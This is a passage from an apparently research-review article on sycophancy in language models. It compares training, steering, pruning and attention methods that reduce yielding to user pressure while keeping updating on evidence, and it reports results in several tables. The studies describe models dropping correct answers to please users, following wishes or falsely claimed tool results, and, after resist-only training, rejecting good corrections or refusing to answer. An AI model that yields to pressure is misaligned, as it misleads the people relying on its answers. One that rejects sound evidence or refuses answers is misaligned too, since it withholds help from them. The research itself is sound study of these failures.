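| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

A model can resist pressure and still update on evidence. Qwen3 yielded to pressure about a quarter as often as Llama 3.1 but updated on reference notes almost as often. On AQuA, Qwen3 gave up only 3.9% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 67.3% of its wrong ones after reading a worked solution.

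The EX-FEVER figures are hard to interpret because the questions have only two possible answers. A model that reversed its answer after any follow-up would score 100% on both yielding and updating. Llama 3.1's scores of 91.2% for yielding and 79.9% for updating may partly reflect this tendency. Researchers could measure how much by sending the model an irrelevant note after it answers.

### Training for one behaviour or for both

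Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO in three ways. The anti-pressure pairs taught it to keep a correct answer when the user pushed back, the updating pairs taught it to correct a wrong answer after reading evidence, and the joint set combined both kinds of pairs. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The updating columns give the result for the reference note first, then for the user's version.

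| Dataset | Yielding, anti-pressure training | Updating, anti-pressure training | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training cut yielding by 32.9 points and updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. The two-answer format may have exaggerated the loss in updating, but it can't explain the losses on AQuA, where each question has five options. Across all models and datasets, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and at least one measure of updating got worse in 9 of those 12. Training only on updating could cause the opposite problem. On AQuA, it raised Llama 3.1's acceptance of the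 reference notes by 15.0 points but also raised its rate of yielding by 11.7 points.

Joint training reduced yielding and improved both measures of updating in 9 of the 16 cases: three for Llama 3.1, two for Llama 3.2, three for Gemma and one for Qwen3. SFT on the preferred responses from the same joint data also succeeded in 9 of 16. Ma and colleagues stress that the trade-off can persist even under joint training, as it did in the other 7 cases, though some of these failed only narrowly. For Gemma on EX-FEVER, for example, yielding fell by 15.4 points and the only loss was 0.5 points of updating on reference notes.

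The failures were more serious with Qwen3. Joint training increased its yielding to pressure on three datasets, including by 17.5 points on TruthfulQA, and anti-pressure DPO increased it on all four datasets. Qwen3 rarely yielded before training, so it had little to gain. A developer should measure how often a model yields before deciding to train against it.

### What the two behaviours share inside the model

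To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the neurons and attention heads behind each behaviour. They scored each component $v$ by how much the follow-up $f$ changed its activity, multiplied by how strongly that activity affects the answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(v(f) - v(\emptyset)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\Big], \qquad m = \log\frac{p(\text{correct answer})}{p(\text{wrong answer})}$$

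Here $v(\emptyset)$ is the component's activity without a follow-up. The 50 highest-scoring neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating overlapped by 38% to 90%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. Each kind of message also moved the model's internal state in an average direction. The cosine between the two directions averaged between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

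Some of this overlap comes from the method. Neurons that help produce the final answer will score highly whatever makes the answer change. Both directions also come from comparing a conversation with a follow-up to one without, so they include any effect of a second message regardless of its content. The results explain why a crude intervention on one behaviour affects the other, but they don't show that the model lacks a separate signal for the quality of the evidence.

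Consistency training also leaves shared parts in place. After training, the cue-carrying heads that Gupta and colleagues studied still accounted for most of the remaining errors.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the behaviours by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it answers. They removed from each direction the part it shared with the other:

$$v_{\text{yield}}^{\perp} = v_{\text{yield}} - \mathrm{proj}_{v_{\text{update}}}(v_{\text{yield}})$$

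and did the same for updating. If the cosine is 0.6, this leaves 80% of the original length. They called a steering setting selective if yielding didn't rise and both measures of updating improved. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36.

Ma and colleagues tested the steering only on TruthfulQA, whose test set has 120 questions, so some of these successes depend on a single question. In the best setting for Llama 3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points, or five, three and one questions. They present the steering as preliminary, and the numbers are too small to support a stronger claim.

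### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a fault in a generally useful process, in which a model revises its answers using information in the prompt. On this account, the model yields because it gives a user's claim too much weight, as it might with a claim from anyone else.

They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. They kept the option the same but varied its source. The sentence could begin "I believe the answer is", or attribute the answer to a friend, a professor of the subject or a standard textbook. In another version, the answer came from a lookup tool that the model called.

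Models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. The user had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party, as Atwell and colleagues also found for most of their models. Models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Most models followed an answer nearly as often when a user said a tool had returned it as when the tool itself returned it. A user can therefore make an answer more persuasive to most models by claiming it came from a tool, which is a reason to train on false reports of tool results as well as false opinions.

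Citing an expert might sway a model only because it hints at what the user believes. Atwell and colleagues expected some of this effect in their third-party condition, since a user who mentions only one opinion may share it. In one prompt used by Shapira and colleagues, a university professor supported one wrong answer and the user supported another. When models changed their answer, they switched to the professor's more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. If they had been responding mainly to the user's opinion, they would have switched to the user's answer more often.

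This sensitivity to sources may not extend to all models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that, in models that process images as well as text, a bare statement of the wrong answer produced sycophantic answers 57.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think. If those models had been weighing the support offered for the wrong answer, the appeal to authority should have swayed them more often than the bare statement.

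### How much useful updating disappears with sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also compared how often each model adopted an answer from a user and from a source described as trustworthy. On half the questions, the model had originally answered wrongly and the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' answers and 27% of credible sources' answers, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 in a test of users' opinions alone, but it was also far less willing to follow a textbook or an expert.

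These averages combine changes toward true claims with changes toward false ones. A model that followed claims only when they were true would score 50% for both kinds of source. Sonnet 5 must have followed nearly all the false claims from credible sources, and Opus 5 must have rejected many true ones. Either behavior could be reasonable, depending on the model's confidence in its own answer and the source's reliability.

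The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts that mentioned only the user and, in two open models, with steering. Sycophancy fell, but so did the models' adoption of credible sources' answers. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. Because the researchers compared each model with itself, differences in confidence between models can't explain these correlations.

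But a high correlation doesn't measure how much useful updating is lost. If three interventions reduced adoption of users' answers by 40, 20 and 10 points and adoption of experts' answers by 8, 4 and 2 points, the correlation between the two reductions would be 1, even though the models would still adopt most of the expert answers they had adopted before.

A pruning experiment gives more direct evidence about the size of the loss. For each weight $w$ in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers used $-w\,\partial\ell/\partial w$ to estimate how much setting it to zero would raise the loss $\ell$ on sycophantic answers. They then set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, excluding those that mattered for ordinary answers. The examples used to choose the weights contained no experts, textbooks or tools.

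On new questions with familiar wordings, pruning reduced the rate of sycophantic answer changes from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on general tests mostly stayed close to the original, including on a test of learning new labels from examples in the prompt. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds towards the claimed answer.

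| Claim | Llama, before and after pruning | Qwen, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |

In Llama, useful corrections lost a larger share of their influence than users' mistakes did. Qwen was somewhat selective, since corrections from reliable sources lost 25% of their influence and users' mistakes lost 42%.

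Of the weights the researchers selected using only claims from reliable sources, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also selected for sycophancy. Two selections for sycophancy using different examples overlapped by 70% and 85%, and weights selected for factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy weights by about 1%. Sycophancy and responding to reliable claims therefore share weights, but less than half as many as two selections for sycophancy, so it may be possible to change one behaviour with less damage to the other.

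### Approval seeking or over-weighted updating

A common explanation of sycophancy is that training on human ratings taught models to seek approval, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would read their answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models could distinguish the two cases, since they used the difference correctly in a separate game where one choice earned points only if the user received the response.

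This is good evidence against a strategy that depends on who is watching, but weaker evidence against a habit learned from approval. A model that earned high ratings for agreeing during training might keep agreeing even when there is nobody to please. Both versions also included a statement that only factual correctness would affect the model's score, which could have weakened any tendency to seek approval in both. Shapira and colleagues regard their account as complementing work on how human ratings reward agreement.

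Some of their other results fit the updating account less well. In one condition, the user only expressed a wish, such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by a wrong option. Wanting an answer is no evidence that it is true, yet these messages changed 57.7% of Llama's correct answers and 73.6% of Qwen's. Either approval-seeking or a tendency to repeat whichever option the prompt names would explain this. A system prompt asking Llama to consider whether the user's claims were correct cut the effect of wishes to 4.3%, but the effect of ordinary opinions and doubts only to 21.8%, so the model could apparently dismiss a wish more easily than an opinion when told to check.

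*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) supports a different account, in which a model registers that the user is wrong and agrees regardless. Across twelve open models, many of the attention heads that distinguish true from false statements also respond when a user asserts a falsehood. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads evidently help the model resist the user, but the finding doesn't explain why the model sometimes agrees despite them. A model could register that a claim conflicts with its knowledge and still give the user's assertion too much weight, just as a person might doubt their own memory when a friend contradicts them.

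*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's attitude, after screening out prompts that contained new evidence. The score is the slope of the model's support against the user's attitude, both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. With a score of 28, a user who goes from 50% to 90% sure of a claim would move the model's support from 50% to about 65%.

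In conversation, the flagship models of August 2026 scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Fable 5 at 19. Botas and colleagues included only tasks where the model should clearly have questioned the claim. A user's belief is no better evidence when it comes with a task, so the increase can't easily be explained by models giving that belief too much weight as evidence. They may instead be following the instruction. A developer who trains only on questions could miss this increase.

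The two accounts lead to different cue lists.

| Decision | If models seek approval | If models over-weight claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cues to train against | The user's wishes, feelings and opinions | Poorly supported claims from anyone |
| Most useful comparison | The same claim from the user and from a third party | The same claim with weak and with strong support |
| Main danger | Leaving the model open to baseless claims from others | Teaching the model to reject good corrections |

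For bare factual claims, the frontier models' answers depended on how reliable the source seemed and hardly at all on the audience, which favours the updating account. The cue list should therefore include unsupported claims from other sources, and training on the list without supported claims for contrast would be risky. Wishes belong on the list under either account.

The updating account may not apply to flattery, which may need separate treatment. Pruning had no consistent effect on how positively the two open models judged users' work or how readily they validated users' feelings.

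### Suppressing pressure and amplifying evidence together

The studies above mostly tried to weaken a single tendency. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, reduced the influence of pressure and increased the influence of evidence within the same prompt. Their method, SPAE, needs no training. The model first copies out any words in the prompt that express pressure and any that provide relevant information. It then answers the original prompt while SPAE reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information.

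If the pressure receives a share $s$ of the attention and SPAE multiplies its weight by $\alpha$, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{\alpha s}{1 - (1-\alpha)s}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a share of 20% falls to about 7%. For the information, SPAE instead sets a higher target share and calculates the multiplier needed to reach it.

He et al. tested this on questions with three competing answers. For example, a model has learned that the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland dates from 1995, an edited passage supports 1987, and the user reports that a professor "said quite clearly that the answer is 2010". The benchmark counts 1987 as correct because it requires the model to follow the passage. Qwen3.8-27B normally answered 2010, but with SPAE it answered 1987. The table gives percentages for Qwen3.5-9B.

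| Method | Followed the user's wrong answer | Followed the passage or note | Followed the passage or note despite pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Rewriting the prompt to remove distractions | 9.3 | 31.3 | 28.6 |
| Increasing attention to relevant text only | 30.8 | 58.2 | 49.5 |
| SPAE on randomly chosen words | 30.2 | 42.0 | 33.5 |
| SPAE | 6.0 | 60.2 | 58.2 |

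Rewriting the prompt reduced the influence of both the user and the passage or note, and increasing attention to relevant text raised both. Only SPAE made models follow the user less and the passage or note more. It widened the gap between the two in all five models tested, by 14 to 35 points. It failed with random words, which shows that it works by selecting the right text rather than by disturbing the model's attention in general.

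SPAE also did well when the pressure and evidence arrived after the model had answered. On Qwen3.5-9B, the rate of following the evidence despite pressure rose from 30.1% to 75.1%. The orthogonalized steering from Ma and colleagues reached 38.7%. A system prompt explaining the difference between information and unsupported claims reached 52.6%, so this model could partly apply the distinction when told about it.

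In this benchmark, though, "evidence" often means text presented as a reference. For TruthfulQA questions, it was a one-line note stating a wrong option. Such a note offers no more support than the user's own claim, so a model that follows it has learned to trust a format. The benchmark also leaves out questions that the model gets wrong at first, so it can't test whether SPAE would suppress a correct suggestion that the model needed. Masking the pressure completely ($\alpha = 0$) lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 92.9% even when the user agreed with the model's correct answer.

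He and colleagues also classify a professor's reported answer as pressure, whereas Shapira and colleagues treat it as a credible source. If a developer used SPAE, a drop in the model's trust in professors would count as a success under the first definition and as a failure to update on evidence under the second. Neither definition shows how often such reports are right, so Yang and Yeung's benchmark gives some sources a track record to compare with the model's confidence.

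## Training data and rewards that distinguish pressure from information

On a two-option question, a model should switch answers when a source's reliability $r$ is higher than its own confidence $p$. To learn this, it needs training examples in which $r$ and $p$ both vary and the right response depends on them. Three published designs each supply part of what is needed. Persuasion-balanced training varies how plausible the competing answers are, but gives no information about who is reliable. Epistemic Independence Training fixes the cue's reliability at chance. The reliability threshold benchmark varies both quantities.

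### Arguments in both directions

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, argue about trivia questions. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second speaker usually adopted the first one's answer. The models then took turns as persuader and listener. The persuader had prompts to use logic, emotion or a show of expertise, and the listener had prompts to agree or to resist. At each turn the model wrote one reply for each prompt, so the conversation branched into a tree. A branch ended when the speakers agreed or after four turns.

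Each reply $y$ scores a point if its answer is correct, plus all the points of the replies that follow from it:

$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \mathrm{children}(y)} s(y')$$

Suppose a speaker who has answered tungsten hears an argument for titanium. If it replies "It's still tungsten" and two later replies also say tungsten, the reply scores 3. If it replies "You're right, it's titanium" and the branch ends there, the reply scores 0. The first reply becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair and the second the rejected one. If the speaker had started with titanium and heard an argument for tungsten, the same scoring would favour switching to tungsten.

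Pairs that reward resistance were more common, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to balance the two kinds. They fine-tuned models on the preferred replies and then applied DPO. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of pair. Their test set contained equal numbers of arguments against correct answers and against wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3.1 70B ended up with the correct answer.

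| Training | Started with a correct answer | Started with a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both, balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Resist-only training nearly eliminated useful corrections. It also didn't help this model keep its correct answers, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer. However, the resist-only version looked best on a separate test that contained only false arguments, adopting 15% of the false claims, compared with 23% for the balanced version and 61% for the untrained model.

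Balanced training also helped against doubt expressed without a reason. After "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced version stayed at 73%. The smaller Llama also became more resistant, but the training lowered its accuracy before any challenge from 62% to 55%.

To find out what the trained model relied on, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict from six features whether Llama 3.1 8B would switch answers. The predictions were right 96.4% of the time with all six features, and 95.9% with just the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the alternative. The weights on the two log-probabilities were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the predictions depended on the ratio between the probabilities. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference.

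This comparison follows from Bayes' rule when every source is equally reliable. The model should switch from A to B when $P(B) \times \mathrm{LR}$ is greater than $P(A)$, where LR is the likelihood ratio. If LR is constant, the decision depends only on $P(B)/P(A)$. The method therefore teaches a model to use its own confidence, but it can't teach the model to weigh sources because the dialogues don't indicate how often a speaker is right. The trained model would probably reject a surprising answer from an expert as readily as the same answer from someone guessing.

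### Cues that are right half the time

In Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to make a model ignore claims about majority opinion. They add a claim such as "90% of people believe option X is better" to two-option questions. The claim names the correct option half the time, so the model gains nothing on average by following it or by doing the opposite. The table shows the reward for a response in the required format.

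| Cue | Model's answer | Format | Correctness | Cue term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | Follows the cue | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Right | Correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Agreeing with a correct cue earns no bonus, so that the model doesn't learn to follow cues in general. With these values, the best policy leans slightly against the cue, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it is to ignore the cue entirely. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to the cued option based on the question alone. Choosing that option earns $1.1q - 0.4(1-q)$ on average, and choosing the other earns $-0.2q + 1.6(1-q)$. The first is larger only if $q$ is above 0.61, so a model that gives the cued option a 55% chance of being right earns more by choosing the other one. Raising the penalty for rejecting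 a correct cue from 0.3 to 1.0 would remove this bias.

The cue terms also produce most of the effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the model ended up about where it started after 200 training steps, even though the cues were still right half the time and so were uninformative.

Qwen3 4B was trained on questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, then tested on 432 questions from other subjects. Its accuracy without any cue rose from 77.0% to 84.4%, so part of each gain below comes from the model answering better in general.

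| Cue in the test | Accuracy when the cue is right | Accuracy when the cue is wrong | Answers that a wrong cue leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim (as in training) | 83.8% → 91.9% | 70.1% → 83.3% | 63.6% → 80.0% |
| Authority claim | 82.5% → 87.9% | 73.1% → 75.6% | 68.5% → 72.9% |
| Distracting remark | 78.8% → 77.5% | 45.9% → 85.0% | 40.6% → 79.7% |

Training reduced the influence of majority claims without eliminating it, since the model was still 8.6 points more accurate when the claim was right than when it was wrong. The improvement carried over weakly to authority claims but not to the order of the options. When the correct option moved to second place, 36.4% of answers stayed the same, compared with 38.6% before training.

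The 39-point gain on distracting remarks is doubtful. Wang and colleagues' examples of these remarks, such as one about a person who collects stamps, don't mention any answer option. The untrained model's four scores on these remarks are also almost identical in the validation and test results, even though the questions differ, so one set may be a copying error. On two other question sets, the share of answers that a distracting remark left unchanged rose by only 0.3 and 4.3 points.

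Balancing correct and wrong cues in training did matter. A version trained only on wrong cues was slightly better at ignoring them, leaving 84.2% of answers unchanged, but it also learned to avoid whatever the majority chose. As a result, the share of answers unchanged by a correct cue fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, compared with 89.7% when the cues were balanced.

Wang and colleagues compared EIT with SFT, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and GroupDRO. The last two learn from groups of data, which here were prompts with and without a cue. GroupDRO trains a model to do well on whichever group it currently handles worst.

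| Method | Accuracy without a cue | Unchanged by a wrong majority claim | Unchanged by a wrong authority claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.0% | 63.6% | 68.5% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| GroupDRO | 81.9% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 82.3% | 76.2% | 74.7% |
| EIT | 84.4% | 80.0% | 72.9% |

EIT did best on the cue it was trained on. IRM was ahead on authority claims, but only by about eight questions. IRM's good result here is consistent with its failures on coloured digits, because the developer had already decided which text was the cue and divided the data accordingly.

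SFT did worst of the four and seems to have taught the model to sound independent more than to think independently. In a sample of 50 responses, the SFT model used phrases about thinking for itself in 89% but checked its answer with a calculation or derivation in only 12%. The EIT model checked its answer this way in 91%. Wang and colleagues caution that the two methods differ in many ways, so imitation may not be the only cause.

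They also tested for excessive scepticism by giving the models authority claims that were always correct. These claims raised the untrained model's accuracy by 7 points and the EIT model's by 13. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that EIT doesn't make a model reject legitimate authority. But by their own definition, an independent model would have gained nothing. Since every claim was correct, a model that trusted all authorities would also have scored as well as one that could tell good authorities from bad.

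A two-option cue that is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1. EIT therefore teaches the model to respond correctly to a worthless cue, but does not teach it how to treat a source that is usually right.

A developer who copies the recipe should also adjust it to the number of options, because with four options an uninformative cue is right a quarter of the time.

### Why the form of a message can't teach reliability

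Many training sets against sycophancy teach a model to keep its answer after one kind of message and change it after another. Yang and Yeung argue that such data can't teach the model which sources to trust. Their argument has four steps, shown here with the metals:

1. A training set contains two kinds of message. After "I think it's B", the preferred response keeps the old answer. After "A lab tested the metals and reports B", the preferred response switches to B.
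2. Suppose that such reports are right 95% of the time. In that case, switching is correct. If they are right only 50% of the time, the model should keep its answer.
3. The prompts and preferred responses are the same in both cases, so the training loss is the same too, whatever the model's parameters.
4. Training therefore produces the same model in both cases, and that model responds wrongly in one of them.

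Adding the lab's accuracy to the prompt doesn't help if every lab in the training set is accurate, because a model that follows all lab reports then has the same loss as one that follows only reports from accurate labs. The data must also include inaccurate labs, with preferred responses that keep the old answer.

The gap is common even in methods that train for both resistance and updating. The five-term reward in *Pressure, What Pressure?* covers resisting pressure, following the context, adopting the position the context supports, avoiding vague agreement and being factually correct. Every context in its training data counts as good evidence, so no term rewards a model for discounting one. Ma and colleagues' joint DPO training has the same limitation because its reference notes always support the correct answer.

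Yang and Yeung tested the argument on Qwen2.5 7B. They trained it to resist bare pressure and to update on a reliable source, and varied the weight on updating. They then tested it on a source with the same wording but a stated reliability of 0.5, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question. The table gives the proportion of correct responses for each source and the sum of the two.

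| Weight on updating | Switched for the reliable source | Kept its answer against the worthless source | Sum for the two sources | Kept its answer under bare pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
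| No training | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| No training, rule stated in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 0.23 |

As the rate of switching for the reliable source rises from 0.00 to 0.97, the rate of rejecting the worthless source falls from 0.85 to 0.00. If the stated reliability had no effect on a model, it would switch equally often for both sources, and these two rates would sum to 1. In the six trained models, the sum is between 0.84 and 1.08. The untrained model's sum is 1.19, so it could distinguish the two sources a little, and the training removed most of that ability.

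Yang and Yeung describe this trade-off as a pattern observed on their benchmark, not a theorem. The four-step argument shows only that the data don't favour a model that distinguishes between sources. Training might still produce such a model by chance, or preserve an ability the model already had.

### Training on the threshold itself

Telling an untrained model how reliable a source is doesn't ensure that the model will use that information properly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen and Gemma models four-option questions with a hint from a predictor. They told the models that the predictor was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The hint still made the suggested answer more likely, even when the stated accuracy was zero. The larger models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often as its stated accuracy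 rose, but a model can do that and still rely too much on a source that is no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues also trained a small transformer on an artificial task, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It ended up following both, though the informative one more strongly. The same problem occurs here in the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on a source's reliability, it does little to teach the model how reliable that source is.

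Yang and Yeung's solution is a benchmark in which the correct action depends on both $r$ and $p$. Each item begins with evidence of stated reliability, which determines $p$. For example, two independent pieces of evidence for A, each with reliability 0.7, give odds of 49 to 9, so $p \approx 0.84$. A source then asserts B and states its own reliability, $r$. The preferred response switches to B if $r > p$ and otherwise keeps A. Since $p$ varies from 0.6 to 0.9, a source with $r = 0.75$ should change the answer on some items and not others. By contrast, the Bayes-BCT targets that Gupta and colleagues tried used a single $r$ for every cue.

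The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B made the correct decision after different kinds of training on these items. IPO is a preference method similar to DPO.

| Training | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| None, rule stated in the prompt | 0.72 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.84 |
| DPO, with "switch" and "keep" examples on separate items | 0.80 |
| IPO | 0.86 |

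DPO worked without counterfactual pairs in which the same item appears once with a reliable source and once with a worthless one. Covering many combinations of $r$ and $p$ across the whole dataset seems to matter instead. After DPO, the model made the correct decision every time on the familiar versions of the reliable and worthless sources, and it kept its answer under bare pressure about 74% of the time. The same recipe worked on Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 0.87 across three runs, although one run reached only 0.74.

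An accuracy of 0.84 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could score nearly as well without using $p$. In training, $r$ was 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, and $p$ was about 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If a test contained every combination equally often, a model that switched whenever $r$ was at least 0.9 would be right in 20 of the 24 combinations, or 83%.

The stated reliability at which the model switched half the time is better evidence. Averaged over three runs, it rose from 0.75 when $p$ was about 0.6 to 0.89 when $p$ was about 0.9. The trained model took its prior confidence into account, but the switching point moved only about half as far as the rule requires.

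SFT scored 0.50 with no clear switching point, so Yang and Yeung concluded that preference optimization is necessary. This conclusion is probably too strong. Ma and colleagues found that SFT succeeded as often as DPO on their joint data, and a later experiment shows that supervised training can teach a model to use a source's record if the targets are probabilities instead of single responses.

The trained model has several other limits:

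- **Stated reliability only.** When an independent audit gave one figure and the source claimed another, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A dishonest source could therefore win it over by claiming to be right 95% of the time.
- **Caution.** On average, the model demanded a reliability about 0.1 higher than the rule requires. It was good at resisting a prestigious expert with a poor record, but too slow to follow an anonymous source with a good one.
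- **Wording.** Training used decimals. Accuracy was 0.81 when the source gave a percentage, but only 0.43 when it gave a frequency, such as being right in about three of four similar cases. With decimal values that were absent from training, accuracy was 0.66.
- **Supplied confidence.** The prompt contains everything needed to calculate $p$. On an ordinary question, the model would have to judge how far to trust its own memory, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

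### Reliability that the model has to infer

Few users state how often they are right. A model sometimes has other information about reliability, such as a source's earlier answers, and two studies have trained models to use it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, put each source's record of correct and wrong reports in the prompt. They assumed that every reliability was equally likely before the record was known, so a source with eight correct reports and two wrong ones has an expected reliability of $(8+1)/(10+2) = 0.75$. They calculated the exact Bayesian probability for each prompt and trained two small models, Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini, to match it. On test prompts that differed from the training data in various ways, the models' probabilities were on average close to the exact ones.

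Models trained on these targets alone could still be swayed by repetition. After eight messages that only relayed an earlier report, Qwen's log-odds had drifted by 1.01, enough to multiply or divide the odds of an answer by about 2.7. Huang and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the loss, one for when a relayed report moves the model's answer and one for when a new observation moves it by the wrong amount. The drift fell to 0.09, and the model still responded to new observations. However, the prompts label which reports are relays, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that, for example, three users have read the same web page.

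*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting closer to a conversation. A model sees how several other models answered five earlier questions, then sees their answers to a new one. The first experiment used two other models, one always right and the other always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained the model by rewarding correct final answers, then tested whether it had learned to use the history by having the other two swap roles on the last question. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse. But when the other models also showed their reasoning, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had learned to judge the current arguments and made little use of the history.

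Their solution separates the two tasks. The model first sees only the history and names the most reliable of the others, earning a reward for a correct choice. It then answers the new question using its own summary of the others' records. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 73.0% to 81.1% when the others gave only answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when they also showed their reasoning. Without this separation, the same reward lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%, because a model that saw everything at once could guess the name from the current answers.

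This is progress on inferring reliability, but the conditions were favourable. There was always one strong source, and the developers knew which it was, so they could reward the model for naming it. The history also doesn't mark which earlier answers were correct, so the model has to work that out, which is hardest on the subjects where it most needs help.

Strong models may already handle cases where the prompt fully describes a source. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which the model had to decide whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts explained how likely the partner was to succeed and what each action cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the others did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Running a test like this makes sense before training a model to follow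 a stated reliability, since some models may not need the training.

### Choosing a design

The right design depends on what the model can know about the source.

| Cue | Suitable design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carries no information | EIT, with cues that are right exactly as often as chance | Reduces the trained cue's influence, with weak transfer to authority claims and none to option order |
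| Comes from a source of known reliability | Preference training over many values of $r$ and $p$ | Works on artificial two-option questions with decimal figures |
| Comes from a source whose reliability the model must infer | Training with track records, either through Bayesian targets or by judging the source before seeing its new answer | Partial success when the prompt contains a record |

Persuasion-balanced training suits corrections that come with an argument, when the model can judge how plausible each answer is but little is known about the speaker. It can be combined with any of the designs in the table.

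No study, including Yang and Yeung's, has solved the third case for ordinary conversation, where users have no track record and their reliability can be judged only from what they write and what they are asking about. The second case is only partly solved, because Yang and Yeung's model treats any figure a source gives for itself as correct.

A developer with access to past answers can sometimes turn the third case into the second by calculating a source's accuracy outside the model and adding it to the prompt. Users must not be able to write in that part of the prompt. The training data should also include sources whose claims about themselves contradict the calculated figure, and the preferred responses should follow that figure.

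## Testing whether the trained model ignores the right cues

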